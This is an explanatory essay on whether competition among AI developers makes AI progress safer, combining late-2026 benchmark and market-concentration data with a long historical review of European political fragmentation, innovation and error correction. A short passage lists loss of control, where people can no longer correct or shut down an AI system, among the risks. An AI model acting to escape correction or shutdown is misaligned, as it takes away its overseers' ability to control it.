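# Does competition among many developers make AI progress safer or more dangerous?

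## What do competition and concentration mean in AI development?

Frontier developers are the small group of organisations that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. At the end of 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. Meta, SpaceX and Amazon in the United States, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, train considerably less capable models. All these organisations compete for customers, staff and investment, and the American and Chinese governments compete with each other partly through them. People who study AI disagree about whether this rivalry makes serious harm more or less likely.

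AI development is multipolar when several independent developers are near the frontier and none can dictate to the rest. It is concentrated when only one project, or a very few under common direction, is at the frontier. Development in late 2026 is multipolar, though the degree depends on what one measures.

### The leading developers at the end of 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of the index, a precaution against developers training their models on the test material.

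In mid-November 2026, four points separated the best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points (Artificial Analysis's page on the model). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 62, five more than its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

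The ranking of leading developers changes within weeks. Google's best model ranked tenth in early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Anthropic held first place on October 27. A Google model took the lead the next day, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic was first again by November 17.

Which company leads also depends on the test. When the current version of the index came out in October, five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot) each had a model in first place on at least one of the nine tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied in October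 on an index from the research group Epoch AI, with Google close behind. A lead of a few points on one index is weak evidence about who is ahead. There is much stronger evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together, because separate testers have found this.

The leading companies keep the weights of their best models private. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose weights are published. The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a model of 3 trillion parameters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones by finding the first date on which a public proprietary model had reached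 the same score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days.

Other measurements show a wider gap. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the Intelligence Index and by 12 on the current one. Barry reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). So "about three months behind" is a fair summary of general ability, but it understates the lag in some of the skills that matter most for safety.

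All of these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, but companies also hold models they have not released. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic kept it from the public. Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users only. Raschka adds that companies may have reached a given score privately before the public date. The real gaps between developers could be larger or smaller than the public ones, and nobody outside the companies can tell which.

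### How many, how close, and for what prize

Someone who calls AI development competitive may mean that there are many developers, that the leaders are close together, or that a lot depends on who gets ahead. These can vary separately. For example, a developer two years ahead of nine others is under little pressure, while two developers a week apart both have reason to hurry, even though each has only one rival.

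The gap matters for safety because a developer with a long lead can practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, and still be first afterwards. The leader can't count on that when it is four points ahead on an index where the top spot changes hands every few weeks.

The prize depends on first-mover advantage, the extra gain from reaching a capability or a market before rivals. In today's market that advantage looks moderate. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports figures from OpenRouter, a platform that routes customers' requests to models from many suppliers. In July 2026 the largest supplier there had 19 percent of usage, and Chinese open-weight models together had about 66 percent, although they were less capable than the best American models. Lower cost may partly explain why customers use models below the top. In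 October OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within 4 points of the leader on the Intelligence Index at about an eighth of the cost per task. OpenRouter is a single platform and its customers may not be typical, but its figures do not look like those of a winner-take-all market.

Winning the race would be worth much more if a lead in AI let a developer build its next system faster and so widen its lead, or if the first developer to reach some capability could use it to shut the others out. Much of the disagreement about racing stems from different views of how likely either scenario is.

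### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. One squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. If five developers hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of a market, its score is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250.

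Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, because n firms with 100/n percent each have an index of n × (100/n)², or 10,000/n. For the five developers, that number is about 4.4. If the two smallest merged, the index would rise to 2,550, equivalent to 3.9 equal firms. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Until 2023 they used a threshold of 2,500.

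Akimitsu gives values of the index for successive stages of AI production. The last column of the table converts them into equal participants.

| What the shares measure | Index | Equal participants |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer (2025) | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of frontier models on OpenRouter, by supplier (July 2026) | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud computing, by company | 1,410 | 7 |
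| Fast memory for AI chips, by company | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Frontier models released, by country (part of 2026) | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic into one chip, by company | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips, by company | about 10,000 | 1 |

The low figure for developers may be misleading because it comes from a list of 164 "frontier" models released in 2025, which includes many organisations well below the top. The list also counts every model equally, whether it set a record or barely qualified. An index of who holds the most capable systems would probably be much higher. Akimitsu also warns against reading market power directly from concentration, since a firm can gain share by being more efficient. Similarly, the index doesn't measure whether the way a market is divided makes it dangerous.

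Counting developers can also mislead because many of them depend on the same few suppliers, as the lower rows of the table show. Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI chips, and that share alone would put the index for these chips at about 7,400. A developer that designs its own chips does not need Nvidia's, but it still needs the packaging and the printing machines, which have hardly any alternative suppliers. Twenty developers that buy from the same source can decide separately when to release a model or how long to test it, but a factory shutdown or an export ban affects them all at once.

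Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, describe how such chokepoints can turn a local shock into a system-wide one. They traced links among about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 public documents, and they warn about circular financing, in which companies invest in one another in a loop. Rivals can also distribute each other's models. Amazon and Google both train models that compete with Anthropic's, but customers can get Claude Fable 5.2 through their cloud services, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Shared training methods raise a similar worry, since separate models could fail in the same way at the same time. However, a narrow supply chain helps a government that wants to restrain every developer at once, because a rule about chips reaches them all.

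### Companies and states

Many companies compete in AI development, but nearly all of them are Chinese or American. For the same list of models, the concentration index in the table is ten times higher by country than by developer. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American organisations released 68. Those two shares alone give a country index of about 4,040. The 2026 figure is higher but less reliable, because it is based on only 23 models.

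Companies and states compete under different conditions. Companies in one country share a government that can impose a common rule (a limit or duty that binds every competitor at once) and courts that can enforce it. No authority has that power over the United States and China. States also have means that companies lack, such as export controls and armed force. Akimitsu recounts that China placed gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

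The two rivalries affect each other. A legal limit on training new models might ease the pressure among American companies but alarm officials in Washington who fear Chinese developers will catch up. Claims that competition helps or harms safety are hard to assess without knowing which rivalry they concern.

### Safer from what?

AI development is safer when it carries a lower risk of serious harm, and four kinds of harm come up in this debate.

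In an accident, an AI system does damage that nobody intended. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct the system or shut it down. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person or group with access to a system, such as launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. War between states could follow if AI shifts the military balance, or if one government believes it soon will and strikes first. A person, company or government could also use an advantage in AI to seize power that nobody else can contest.

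A market structure can lower one of these risks and raise another. Open-weight models, for example, put strong systems in many hands, which makes it harder for any one developer to dominate the rest, but their makers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. If Barry's estimate holds, defenders have six or seven months after a closed model reaches a given level of hacking skill before anyone can download a model that matches it. A single project, by contrast, could guard its systems tightly and would have no close competitor, but whoever directed it would hold an unusual amount of power, and a hostile state might attack it before it finished.

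### The main answers

Some people think that many developers check one another. If one makes a mistake, others who chose differently can expose it and offer an alternative. This is a form of error correction, which means noticing and reversing mistaken choices. Competition may even produce a race to the top, in which rivals raise their safety standards in turn because good standards win customers, staff or political favour. Others expect a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its standards for fear of losing ground, and the others follow the least careful. Many who expect this conclude that one project, or a very few under common direction, would be safer because it could take its time. Critics reply that nobody could correct such a project if it went wrong, or resist the people in charge of it. Still others think the number of developers matters less than the rules they work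 under. On this view, five companies that must all pass the same independent tests before a release could be safer than either one company that answers to nobody or five companies without such a rule.

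## Did political division make Europe more innovative?

The belief that many rivals learn faster than a single authority is much older than AI, and its best-known example is Europe. After the Roman Empire fell in the west, no later empire held most of the continent for long, and industrialisation began in this divided Europe. Many historians think that political fragmentation, the division of a region among independent states, is a large part of the reason. If they are right, Europe's history supports the idea that independent competitors find and keep more good ideas than one organisation would. It would not show that competition is safe, since the same states fought frequent wars.

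### The argument from Montesquieu to Scheidel

Eighteenth-century writers saw Europe's divisions as a strength. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, traces the argument to Montesquieu, who linked European liberty to geography in 1748, and to the philosopher David Hume. Edward Gibbon, the historian of Rome's decline, counted twelve kingdoms, three republics and many smaller states in the Europe of his day. He thought "the emulation of so many active rivals" made knowledge and industry advance faster. The economic historian Joel Mokyr quotes this passage in a VoxEU column based on his book *A Culture of Growth* (2016).

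In Mokyr's account, a ruler who suppressed new ideas risked losing the people who had them, because a thinker in trouble could find refuge or a printer abroad. No ruler could close off inquiry across the whole continent. Rivalry also gave governments a reason to want new techniques. Mokyr's examples range from Peter the Great's reforms in Russia to American alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, adds that European states eagerly copied one another's firearms, drill and fortifications, so successful designs spread.

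Eric Jones developed the argument in *The European Miracle* (1981), which credits Europe's "states system" with competition and variety. Jones considered the system necessary but not sufficient for economic development, according to the survey of the debate in Delabastita, Hoste and Maes (2026), *Political fragmentation and the spatial allocation of human capital*. On this view, the system could have existed for centuries without producing development.

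Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) makes the boldest version of the case. Two thousand years ago, the Roman Empire and Han China both used taxes to pay for professional officials and standing armies. Both empires later collapsed. The Sui dynasty reunited China in the sixth century, but nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. In a review of the book, Koyama explains that the Roman tax system slowly disappeared, so medieval kings were poor and had to bargain with their nobles. Parliaments, self-governing cities and public debt developed under these weak rulers. A would-be emperor would have had to defeat the cities, the nobles and the Church as well as the rival kings. Scheidel concludes, "without polycentrism, no modernity", where polycentrism means having many centres of power.

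### Why did Europe stay divided?

Whatever kept Europe divided may also have helped its economy in other ways, so the causes of division matter for judging its effects. Jared Diamond made one explanation famous in 1997. Mountains, forests and jagged coasts broke Europe into separate compartments, while China had a large, fertile and open core. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested this idea by simulating how states form and grow between 1000 BCE and 1500 CE. The simulation works as follows:

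1. The researchers divide the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about as far as a healthy adult walks in a day. China covers 1,415 of them and western Europe 1,285.
2. They give each hexagon a value for ruggedness, for extreme heat or cold, and for the food it could produce from the cereals then available.
3. At the start, every hexagon is an independent state. The simulation then runs for 500 rounds of five years each.
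4. In each round, a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour. Conflict is more likely over fertile land, which is worth more to an invader, and less likely across the sea.
5. If the two hexagons belong to different states, there is a war. State *i* defeats state *j* with probability Yᵢ / [(Yᵢ + Yⱼ) × (1 + d)]. Y is the total productivity of a state's land, and d measures how hard terrain and climate make conquest. The winner takes only the losing hexagon, not the whole state.
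6. Hexagons on a state's border may break away. The risk is higher in difficult terrain and in states with long borders.

A state with twice its rival's resources wins two wars in three on easy ground, where d is 0. In very rugged terrain, where d is 2, it wins two wars in nine, and two wars in three end without conquest. Small states therefore last longer behind mountains. On open and fertile land, a state that gets ahead has more resources for the next war and tends to keep growing.

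Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times and measured unification with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from each state's share of land. On a scale from 0 to 1, China's index passes 0.5 around the year 500 and approaches 1 by 1500. Europe's is still about 0.2 at the end, the same as if five states held equal amounts of land.

They then removed parts of the geography to see which ones mattered. Making all land equally productive hardly changed the result. Without obstacles from terrain, climate or sea, Europe still united later than China, but only by a few centuries. The two regions united at a similar pace only when the researchers removed both the obstacles and the differences in farmland.

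The simulation offers an explanation of why Europe was divided. It doesn't show that division caused growth, because borders in the simulation have no effect on invention or income.

The model has critics even as an account of division. One common objection is that China is more mountainous than Europe. About 33 percent of China's traditional farming regions lie above 1,000 metres, compared with 6 percent of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that where the mountains are matters more than how much land they cover, because Europe's mountains separate its fertile regions, while China's mostly surround the northern plain. Turchin objects that China's unifiers historically came from the area around Xi'an, in the north-west, more often than from anywhere else, yet only one of the 49 centres of unification in the 2020 version of the model lay near Xi'an.

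Turchin prefers an explanation based on the steppe, the grassland that stretches from Manchuria to the lower Danube. Mounted nomads raided the farming societies next to it, and those societies combined into large states to defend themselves. Western Europe was too far away to face the same pressure.

If this is correct, the comparison with China is harder to interpret. Distance from the steppe would have kept Europe divided and also spared it many invasions, and having fewer invasions could have helped growth even under a single ruler. Koyama notes that war was more common in Europe than in China but that the most devastating premodern wars took place in China.

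### Did choice among rulers help cities grow?

Comparisons within Europe avoid some of these problems because researchers can follow the same city before and after its institutions changed. Cox (2017), in *Political Institutions, Economic Liberty, and the Great Divergence*, argues that division should help trade when rulers control alternative routes and have to compete for traffic. If several rulers instead control parts of a single route, merchants have to pay a toll to each of them, as they did on the Rhine in the thirteenth century.

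Suppose transport costs 4 percent of the goods' price on route A and 7 percent on route B. The ruler of A can charge a toll of up to 3 percent before merchants switch. A ruler who held both routes could charge whatever raised the most revenue. Now suppose route B's realm gains a parliament that stops surprise charges, and merchants value this security at 1 percent of the price. The ruler of A must cut the toll to 2 percent to keep them, even though nothing has changed in A's realm.

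Something similar happened to the Champagne fairs, the main European market for textiles and spices in the thirteenth century. When the rulers of Savoy and France raised the fees merchants paid on the way to the fairs, Venetian and Genoese merchants improved their galleys and sailed to Bruges instead. The Count of Savoy lowered his tolls in 1295 and again in 1300, but the fairs had effectively ended by 1350.

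To see whether this kind of freedom mattered more widely, Cox used population figures for 1,033 cities in Europe and Asia between 600 and 1800, reasoning that cities that trade freely should grow together. For each city, Cox added up the populations of all other cities in its region, giving distant ones less weight, and checked whether the city grew when this total grew. Between 600 and 1100, Cox found no significant positive link anywhere. Between 1200 and 1800, after controls for each city's fixed features and for shocks to each region, the link was positive and significant only in Western Europe.

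Within Western Europe, cities that gained self-government grew about 10 percent faster afterwards. Cities whose realms gained a national parliament grew about 16 percent faster, and their growth also became about 50 percent more sensitive to growth nearby. Cities without a parliament responded to growth in neighbouring cities that had one, as the toll example would predict. In France, the link between cities' growth tripled in strength while the Estates General, the national assembly, controlled taxes, and it faded once the assembly lost that power.

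These results support a combination of division and representative government, not division alone. Western Europe was already divided for much of the period before 1200, and its cities did not grow together then. The role of parliaments is also disputed, since Carles Boix used much the same data and concluded that they were irrelevant to growth. Cox attributes the disagreement to Boix's measure, how often parliaments met, which may mostly reflect how often kings needed money for war. Either way, city growth is a measure of trade and prosperity, and cities can grow without new inventions.

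Serafinelli and Tabellini, whose approach Delabastita and colleagues partly follow, came closer to measuring innovation. They matched 21,906 artists, scientists, writers and business people born between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries to European cities. In the century when a city became a self-governing commune, the number of famous creative people born there, relative to its population, rose by about a quarter of the average, and it rose further in the next century. The inflow of famous migrants almost doubled. Neither city size nor real wages predicted these changes.

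A city might have gained self-government because it was already becoming more open and lively. To reduce this problem, Serafinelli and Tabellini used the spread of self-government in the surrounding region to predict which cities would gain it, and found a larger effect, of almost half the average. Their data come largely from Wikipedia, which covers recent and Western people better than others, though their comparisons between cities and between centuries allow for some of this bias. But self-government within a city differs from division between states. Weak rulers may have made it easier for cities to govern themselves, but a large state can also grant its cities autonomy.

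### Why didn't other divided regions industrialise first?

The Indian subcontinent and the Middle East were politically divided for much of their history, and Africa even more so. If division were enough, one of them might have industrialised before or alongside Europe. Mokyr raises this objection in the VoxEU column and answers it with an argument about the size of the audience for new ideas.

Political division can discourage innovation, because an author or inventor who can reach only one small state has less to gain. Writing a book on astronomy, for example, takes as much work for a hundred readers as for ten thousand. The manufacturer Matthew Boulton made the same point in 1769, when he told James Watt that steam engines were not worth making for only three counties but were well worth making "for all the world".

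European scholars escaped this problem because they formed a single community even though their rulers were divided. They wrote in Latin and shared a classical and Christian education. They also travelled. The Dutch humanist Erasmus, for example, moved between Leuven, England and Basel, and spent time in Turin and Venice. After 1500, printing and better postal services carried their work further. They called their community the Republic of Letters, and expected one another to publish their findings and let anyone challenge them. When William Harvey argued that blood circulates, medical schools across Europe first condemned the idea, then tested it and eventually accepted it.

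In Mokyr's view, political division protected thinkers from any single ruler, and the shared intellectual community gave each new idea a large audience and many critics. Neither would have been enough alone, so rivals who kept their discoveries secret would have lost much of the benefit of there being many of them.

There is some evidence that such a community existed. De la Croix, Docquier and colleagues (2024), in *The Academic Market and The Rise of Universities*, collected data on thousands of scholars between 1000 and 1800 and built an index of their ability. Scholars gathered in the best universities. More able scholars moved further and gave more weight to a university's quality in choosing where to go, as one would expect in a single market for talent. Their simulations suggest that this market helped universities produce more. However, this evidence is more about the shared community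 than about political division, since scholars can also move between universities inside an empire, perhaps more easily.

A common language cannot be the whole explanation either, since Arabic connected scholars across a divided Islamic world much as Latin did in Europe. Mokyr's argument must rest on the combination of a common language, printing, postal services and the habit of open criticism, and it is hard to say which of these the other regions lacked at the relevant time.

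Another reply, from Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, is that Europe consisted largely of medium-sized states, while Southeast Asia had many tiny, fragile ones. Very small states can be inventive and rich, but they struggle to survive. Koyama cites the city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy, which prospered for centuries until they could no longer afford to defend themselves against larger neighbours.

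Both replies are plausible, but they add conditions to a theory that began with political division. It now also requires states of the right size and a shared scholarly community, and Cox's results suggest adding parliaments. Each new condition rules out more regions, until Europe is almost the only case left.

### Song China

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), China was a leader in technology and trade. Movable type and the use of the compass at sea both date from this period. This is evidence against the view that a large unified state must stifle invention.

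Supporters of the fragmentation thesis usually reply that the Song boom did not last. Koyama, borrowing a term from the historian Jack Goldstone, calls it an "efflorescence," a period of growth based on commerce and cities that did not turn into continuous growth based on innovation. A single government could also reverse the growth. The founder of the Ming dynasty, who took power in 1368, broke up merchant families on the lower Yangzi and banned sea travel. Cox finds that growth in Chinese cities was least connected around 1400, soon after these measures. When trade revived from the sixteenth century, the connection was still less than half as strong as in Western Europe.

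The Song period is also a doubtful example of unity. The dynasty shared the region with powerful rival states and lost northern China to one of them in the twelfth century. Turchin cites evidence that China was more inventive when it was divided. Confucianism, Taoism and Legalism all developed around the Warring States period, before the first unification in 221 BCE, and gunpowder weapons improved quickly in times of division but hardly at all under unified rule. Weapons are a biased test, though, because governments at war have more reason to improve them. The Song case shows that a large state can be highly inventive for generations, but it is weaker evidence on whether Song China would have done better or worse without its rivals.

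### The cost of borders

Borders can also hinder the movement of people that the thesis depends on. Delabastita and colleagues used the places where notable Europeans were born and died to estimate migration between regions from 1500 to 1800. They focused on people likely to carry useful knowledge, such as academics, inventors, artists, clergy and merchants. After allowing for distance, population and lasting features of each region, they found that migration was about 2.7 times as high between regions in the same realm as between regions in different realms.

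Regions in the same realm may share a language or customs, which would raise migration between them even if borders had no effect. Delabastita and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when borders moved. Before two regions joined the same realm, migration between them followed the same trend as between similar pairs that stayed apart. A century after they joined, migration was about 91 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

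This migration seems to have contributed to growth. Having 10 percent more of these notable people increased a region's urban population by about 2 percent. Nobles, soldiers and statesmen had no such effect, which suggests that knowledge mattered, not just the presence of important people.

These results are compatible with the thesis. The option of leaving may restrain a ruler even if few people use it, and a border that discourages a merchant from moving may still protect a heretic who has crossed it. But the results make it harder to claim that division simply gave talented people more choice, because it gave them more rulers to choose from but also made each move harder. Among other historians, Stephan Epstein blamed Europe's overlapping jurisdictions for much of its economic inefficiency, and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Bin Wong think political competition in Europe mainly hindered growth.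 Cox, who is sympathetic to the thesis, says there is "no consensual verdict" in the literature on whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

### How strong is the causal claim?

Sustained industrial growth began only once, so historians cannot compare many divided regions that industrialised with many united ones that did not. Turchin, who finds Scheidel's argument persuasive overall, warns that an explanation based on a feature unique to Europe is impossible to test. Europe had many such features, including coal in England, easy access to the Americas and unusual marriage customs. Scheidel answers the point about the Americas by arguing that competition between states drove Europeans overseas. That may be right, but it depends on what a united Europe would have done.

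One way to address this problem is to look for innovation in other divided regions. Turchin lists ancient Greece, China's Warring States, medieval northern Italy and the Hanseatic League of northern European trading cities. The list gives the thesis some support, but it includes only regions that were inventive. A fair test would start from all regions with competing states, including those in India, Africa and Southeast Asia that historians have studied less, and count how many became unusually inventive.

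Comparisons within Europe have better data, but they can miss the most important effect, that of division on the continent as a whole. If an invention made in one state soon spread to the others, a large kingdom such as France gained as much from Europe's division as a small principality did. Comparing the two would show no benefit from division, even if innovation across the continent depended on it.

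Given the timing, other causes may also have contributed. Western Europe was divided from about the sixth century, but on the figures Cox uses, its incomes pulled ahead only around 1500, and the gap became dramatic around 1800. Cox suggests that wars, self-serving urban elites and population growth used up the early gains.

There is fairly good evidence that some Europeans benefited from having several rulers to choose from, and that self-governing cities attracted and produced more creative people. The evidence that a united Europe would not have industrialised is much weaker. Koyama, who has argued in his own research that fragmentation was important, concedes that nobody yet knows "how much it mattered".

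## Did rival states correct one another's mistakes?

Even if political division made Europe more inventive, it may not have made Europeans better at giving up harmful choices. A useful technique tends to spread because it benefits whoever adopts it. A harmful policy can also be popular or profitable, and then the government that chose it has little reason to stop.

Error correction between rival states can mean that people in other states avoid or repair a mistake while the ruler who made it carries on, or that the ruler sees other states doing better and changes course. The second happened less often.

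### Leaving and publishing abroad

In 1685 Louis XIV of France revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had given French Protestants (Huguenots) limited freedom of worship since 1598. He outlawed their services and forbade them to emigrate. Historians estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 left anyway, mostly for the Dutch Republic, England and the German states. Many were skilled craftsmen or merchants. Within weeks of the revocation, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia offered them land and tax relief.

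The philosopher Pierre Bayle moved to Rotterdam in 1681, after the French government closed the Protestant academy where he taught. There he argued for religious toleration and edited a journal that reviewed new books for readers across Europe. French officials could not reach Bayle, but they arrested his brother, a pastor, who died in prison in 1685.

Exile saved people and skills but did not change French policy. In 1689 Vauban, Louis XIV's military engineer, reported how many sailors, soldiers and craftsmen France had lost to its enemies, and urged him to let the Huguenots return. Louis refused, and the crown restored basic civil rights to Protestants only in 1787. Most Huguenots never left, because those who left lost their property, and courts sent men caught at the border to row in the galleys.

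Books could cross borders more easily than families. The Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and banned his *Dialogue* on the motion of the Earth. In the VoxEU column, Mokyr notes that a new edition appeared in Strasbourg two years later, and that a publisher in Leiden printed Galileo's last book, the *Discorsi*, in 1638. Even the tolerant Dutch Republic had censors, and Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam put "Hamburg" on the title page of the *Tractatus* to mislead them.

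Foreign printers limited the damage from Rome's mistake in banning Galileo's *Dialogue*, because they let astronomers elsewhere go on reading and testing his work. But the Catholic Church kept the book on its banned list until 1835.

### Asking another patron

In *How to Get Rich*, Diamond uses Christopher Columbus to show the value of having many rulers to ask. He says Columbus failed to find support in Italy, France and Portugal, then from two Spanish dukes, and then from the king and queen of Spain, who agreed when he asked them again on his seventh attempt. The real order of events was messier, since Columbus made his first serious bid in Portugal and his brother took the plan to England and France. But Diamond is right that no single refusal could end the project.

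However, the experts who advised against the voyage had good reasons. Columbus thought Japan was less than a quarter of its true distance from the Canary Islands, and his crews would have starved if an unknown continent had not been in the way. Someone who needs only one patron can get money for a bad plan as well as a good one, even if most of the people who judge it are right to say no.

Whether the voyage was a success also depends on whose interests are counted. Diamond notes that eleven European countries soon joined the competition for colonies. This brought conquest and epidemics that killed most of the people of the Americas. A European ruler who thought conquest was wrong could stay out of it but could not stop the others.

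### Copying a neighbour

Smallpox inoculation is a better example of one country learning from another. Doctors gave patients a mild case of the disease to protect them from a severe one. The practice reached England from the Ottoman Empire in 1721. The physician James Jurin collected figures showing that about one in 50 inoculated people died, compared with about one in six or seven of those who caught smallpox naturally. Voltaire held up England as an example to French readers in 1733, but many French doctors and clergy remained opposed, and in 1763 the high court in Paris banned inoculation within the city. Louis XV died of smallpox in 1774, and his successor, Louis XVI, had himself inoculated less than six weeks later.

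In this case the French did reverse their mistake. They could compare death rates across the Channel, and the people who refused inoculation ran much of the risk themselves. Even so, the reversal took about 50 years and came only after a king had died of smallpox.

### Did one decision end China's ocean voyages?

The standard example of a mistake that nobody could correct is the decision by Ming China's court to stop sending out Zheng He's fleets. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral led seven fleets to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. A typical fleet had more than 300 ships and 28,000 people, according to *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans*.

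In Diamond's account, a faction opposed to China's navy gained power in 1432 under a new emperor, who had the shipyards dismantled. Because one ruler governed the whole country, the order applied everywhere, and China lost its tradition of building ocean-going ships.

Several details of this story are wrong or doubtful. China had no new emperor in 1432, since the Xuande emperor, who sent out the last fleet, reigned until 1435. Stopping the voyages may also have been sensible. *The Zheng He Voyages* (Wade, 2004) describes them as one of three parts of the Yongle emperor's expansion to the south, along with the colonisation of Yunnan and the invasion of Dai Viet, in what is now northern Vietnam. The invasion involved 800,000 troops according to the official Ming history, or 215,000 by a modern estimate. The Ming made Dai Viet a province in 1407 and held it until the Vietnamese drove them out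 in 1428. The end of the voyages a few years later looks like part of a wider retreat from expensive ambitions.

Scheidel also uses the voyages to argue against unified rule, but on his view launching the fleets was as much of a mistake as ending them. Koyama reports that he calls the voyages "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making" because the court started them at enormous cost, for no material benefit, and then stopped them just as suddenly.

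The Chinese did not give up seafaring either. The Ming founder banned private overseas trade in 1374, decades before Zheng He sailed, but for a long time officials hardly enforced the ban. Merchants who cooperated with coastal patrols could keep trading, according to *The Golden Age of the Wakō*. Kung and Ma (2014), in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, studied what happened when the government enforced the ban strictly between 1550 and 1567. Pirate attacks increased everywhere along the coast, but the increase was 1.3 times greater in areas suited to making silk, where merchants had more trade to lose. Some of the pirates were former traders. The court relaxed the ban in 1567.

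A unified empire therefore did correct this mistake, because its own subjects made the ban too costly to enforce. It did so nearly two centuries after first imposing the ban, but only 17 years after it began enforcing it strictly.

Diamond is still right that a single government can impose one mistake on a whole civilisation, and the Cultural Revolution is a clearer example than the fleets. In 1966 China's leaders shut schools and universities across the country, and the national university entrance examination did not resume until 1977. No European leader of the time could have closed every university on the continent.

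### Witch trials and competition between churches

Rivalry can also cause mistakes. European courts tried at least 80,000 people for witchcraft between about 1520 and 1700 and executed about half of them. In *Witch Trials*, Leeson and Russ (2017) argue that competition between churches was the main reason for the trials.

Many medieval Europeans believed in witches, but the Catholic Church had few rivals and rarely prosecuted anyone for witchcraft. After the Reformation, Catholic and Protestant leaders had to compete for followers. Prosecuting witches let a church advertise its power to protect people from the Devil. The Catholic Church had less need to advertise in countries where nearly everyone remained loyal to it, such as Portugal, which executed only seven people for witchcraft. But even where it dominated, in Portugal, Spain and Italy, the Church used inquisitions to attack Protestants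 and other suspected heretics directly.

To test the theory, Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people tried in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. They had no consistent figures for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place, so they used 424 battles from Europe's wars of religion as a measure of religious competition. They then compared battles and trials in each country and decade from 1500 to 1699.

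Each additional battle was associated with about 8 percent more people on trial. The figure was about 3 percent after allowing for lasting differences between countries and changes that affected all of them. On the lower estimate, a country with ten more battles in a decade would try about 36 percent more people. Battles in later decades did not predict trials in earlier ones, which makes it less likely that a slow-moving trend explains both the battles and the trials. Cold weather, a popular alternative explanation, had no significant effect.

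Battles are a crude measure of competition, though. Switzerland had only 4 of the battles but 9,796 of the defendants, while the Netherlands had 54 battles and 369 defendants. Swiss churches may have competed fiercely without fighting. But Finland had none of the battles and its Lutheran church had no serious rival, yet it tried more people relative to its population than Germany did. The results support the view that religious competition made witch trials worse in some places, but competition cannot have been the only cause.

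There is also direct evidence that rivals copied one another. In 1628 Protestants in the German town of Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches because Catholic Würzburg and Bamberg were doing so. The book trade that kept Galileo's work in circulation also spread *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook for witch-hunters first published in 1487 that went through more than 25 editions by 1620.

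Nobody could easily see that the trials were useless. If a town executed people as witches after a bad harvest and the next harvest was good, the executions seemed to have worked. If the next harvest was also bad, people could suppose there were more witches to find.

The number of trials fell sharply around 1650. Leeson and Russ point to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which fixed the official religion of each territory in the Holy Roman Empire as it had been in 1624. Churches there could no longer win territory from one another, so they had less reason to advertise.

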